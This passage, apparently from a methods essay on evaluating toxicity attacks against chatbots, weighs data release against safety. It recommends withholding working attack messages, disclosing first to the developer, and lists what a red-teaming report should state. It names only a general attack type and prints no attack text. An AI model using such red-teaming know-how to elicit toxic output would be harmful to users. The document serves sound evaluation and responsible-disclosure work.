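Singh argues that readers can check a comparison only if researchers release the result for every item. For a toxicity test, this conflicts with safety because the items include abusive replies and attack messages that still work. Mehrabi and colleagues released their code and data publicly and acknowledged that others could misuse the attack. Wan and colleagues plan to release model responses for research use with a content warning.

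Readers can do much of the checking without the conversation text. A file with one row per conversation could hold an anonymous history number, the version, the judge's score, each rater's verdicts and the sampling weight. Readers could then recompute the joint success rate at any minimum, compare the attacks history by history, and see where the raters disagreed. The tester can also publish the control messages, rating instructions, toxicity policy and analysis code.

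I would withhold the attack messages and the program that writes them for as long as they work, tell the chatbot's developer first, and give researchers access on request. The public report can describe the kind of message, such as a complaint that invites agreement, without quoting any. Before showing the developer a toxic reply as evidence of a weakness, the tester should resend the same message several times. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures this separately, as the share of failures that recur in independent trials.

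A report needs to state at least:

- the claim, the chatbot's exact version and settings, and the dates of testing
- the source, length and number of the conversation histories, and what the control messages were
- the number of attempts per history, and which data the tester used to adjust the attacks
- the definition of toxicity, the judge and threshold, and the judge's errors for each attack separately
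- what the quality raters saw, how well they agreed, and when the tester fixed the minimum
- the toxic-reply rates with and without the attack and the joint success rate, all with intervals, plus the joint rate at other minimums
- the margin and interval behind any claim that the attack preserves quality
- what the tester has withheld, and how other researchers can get access to it
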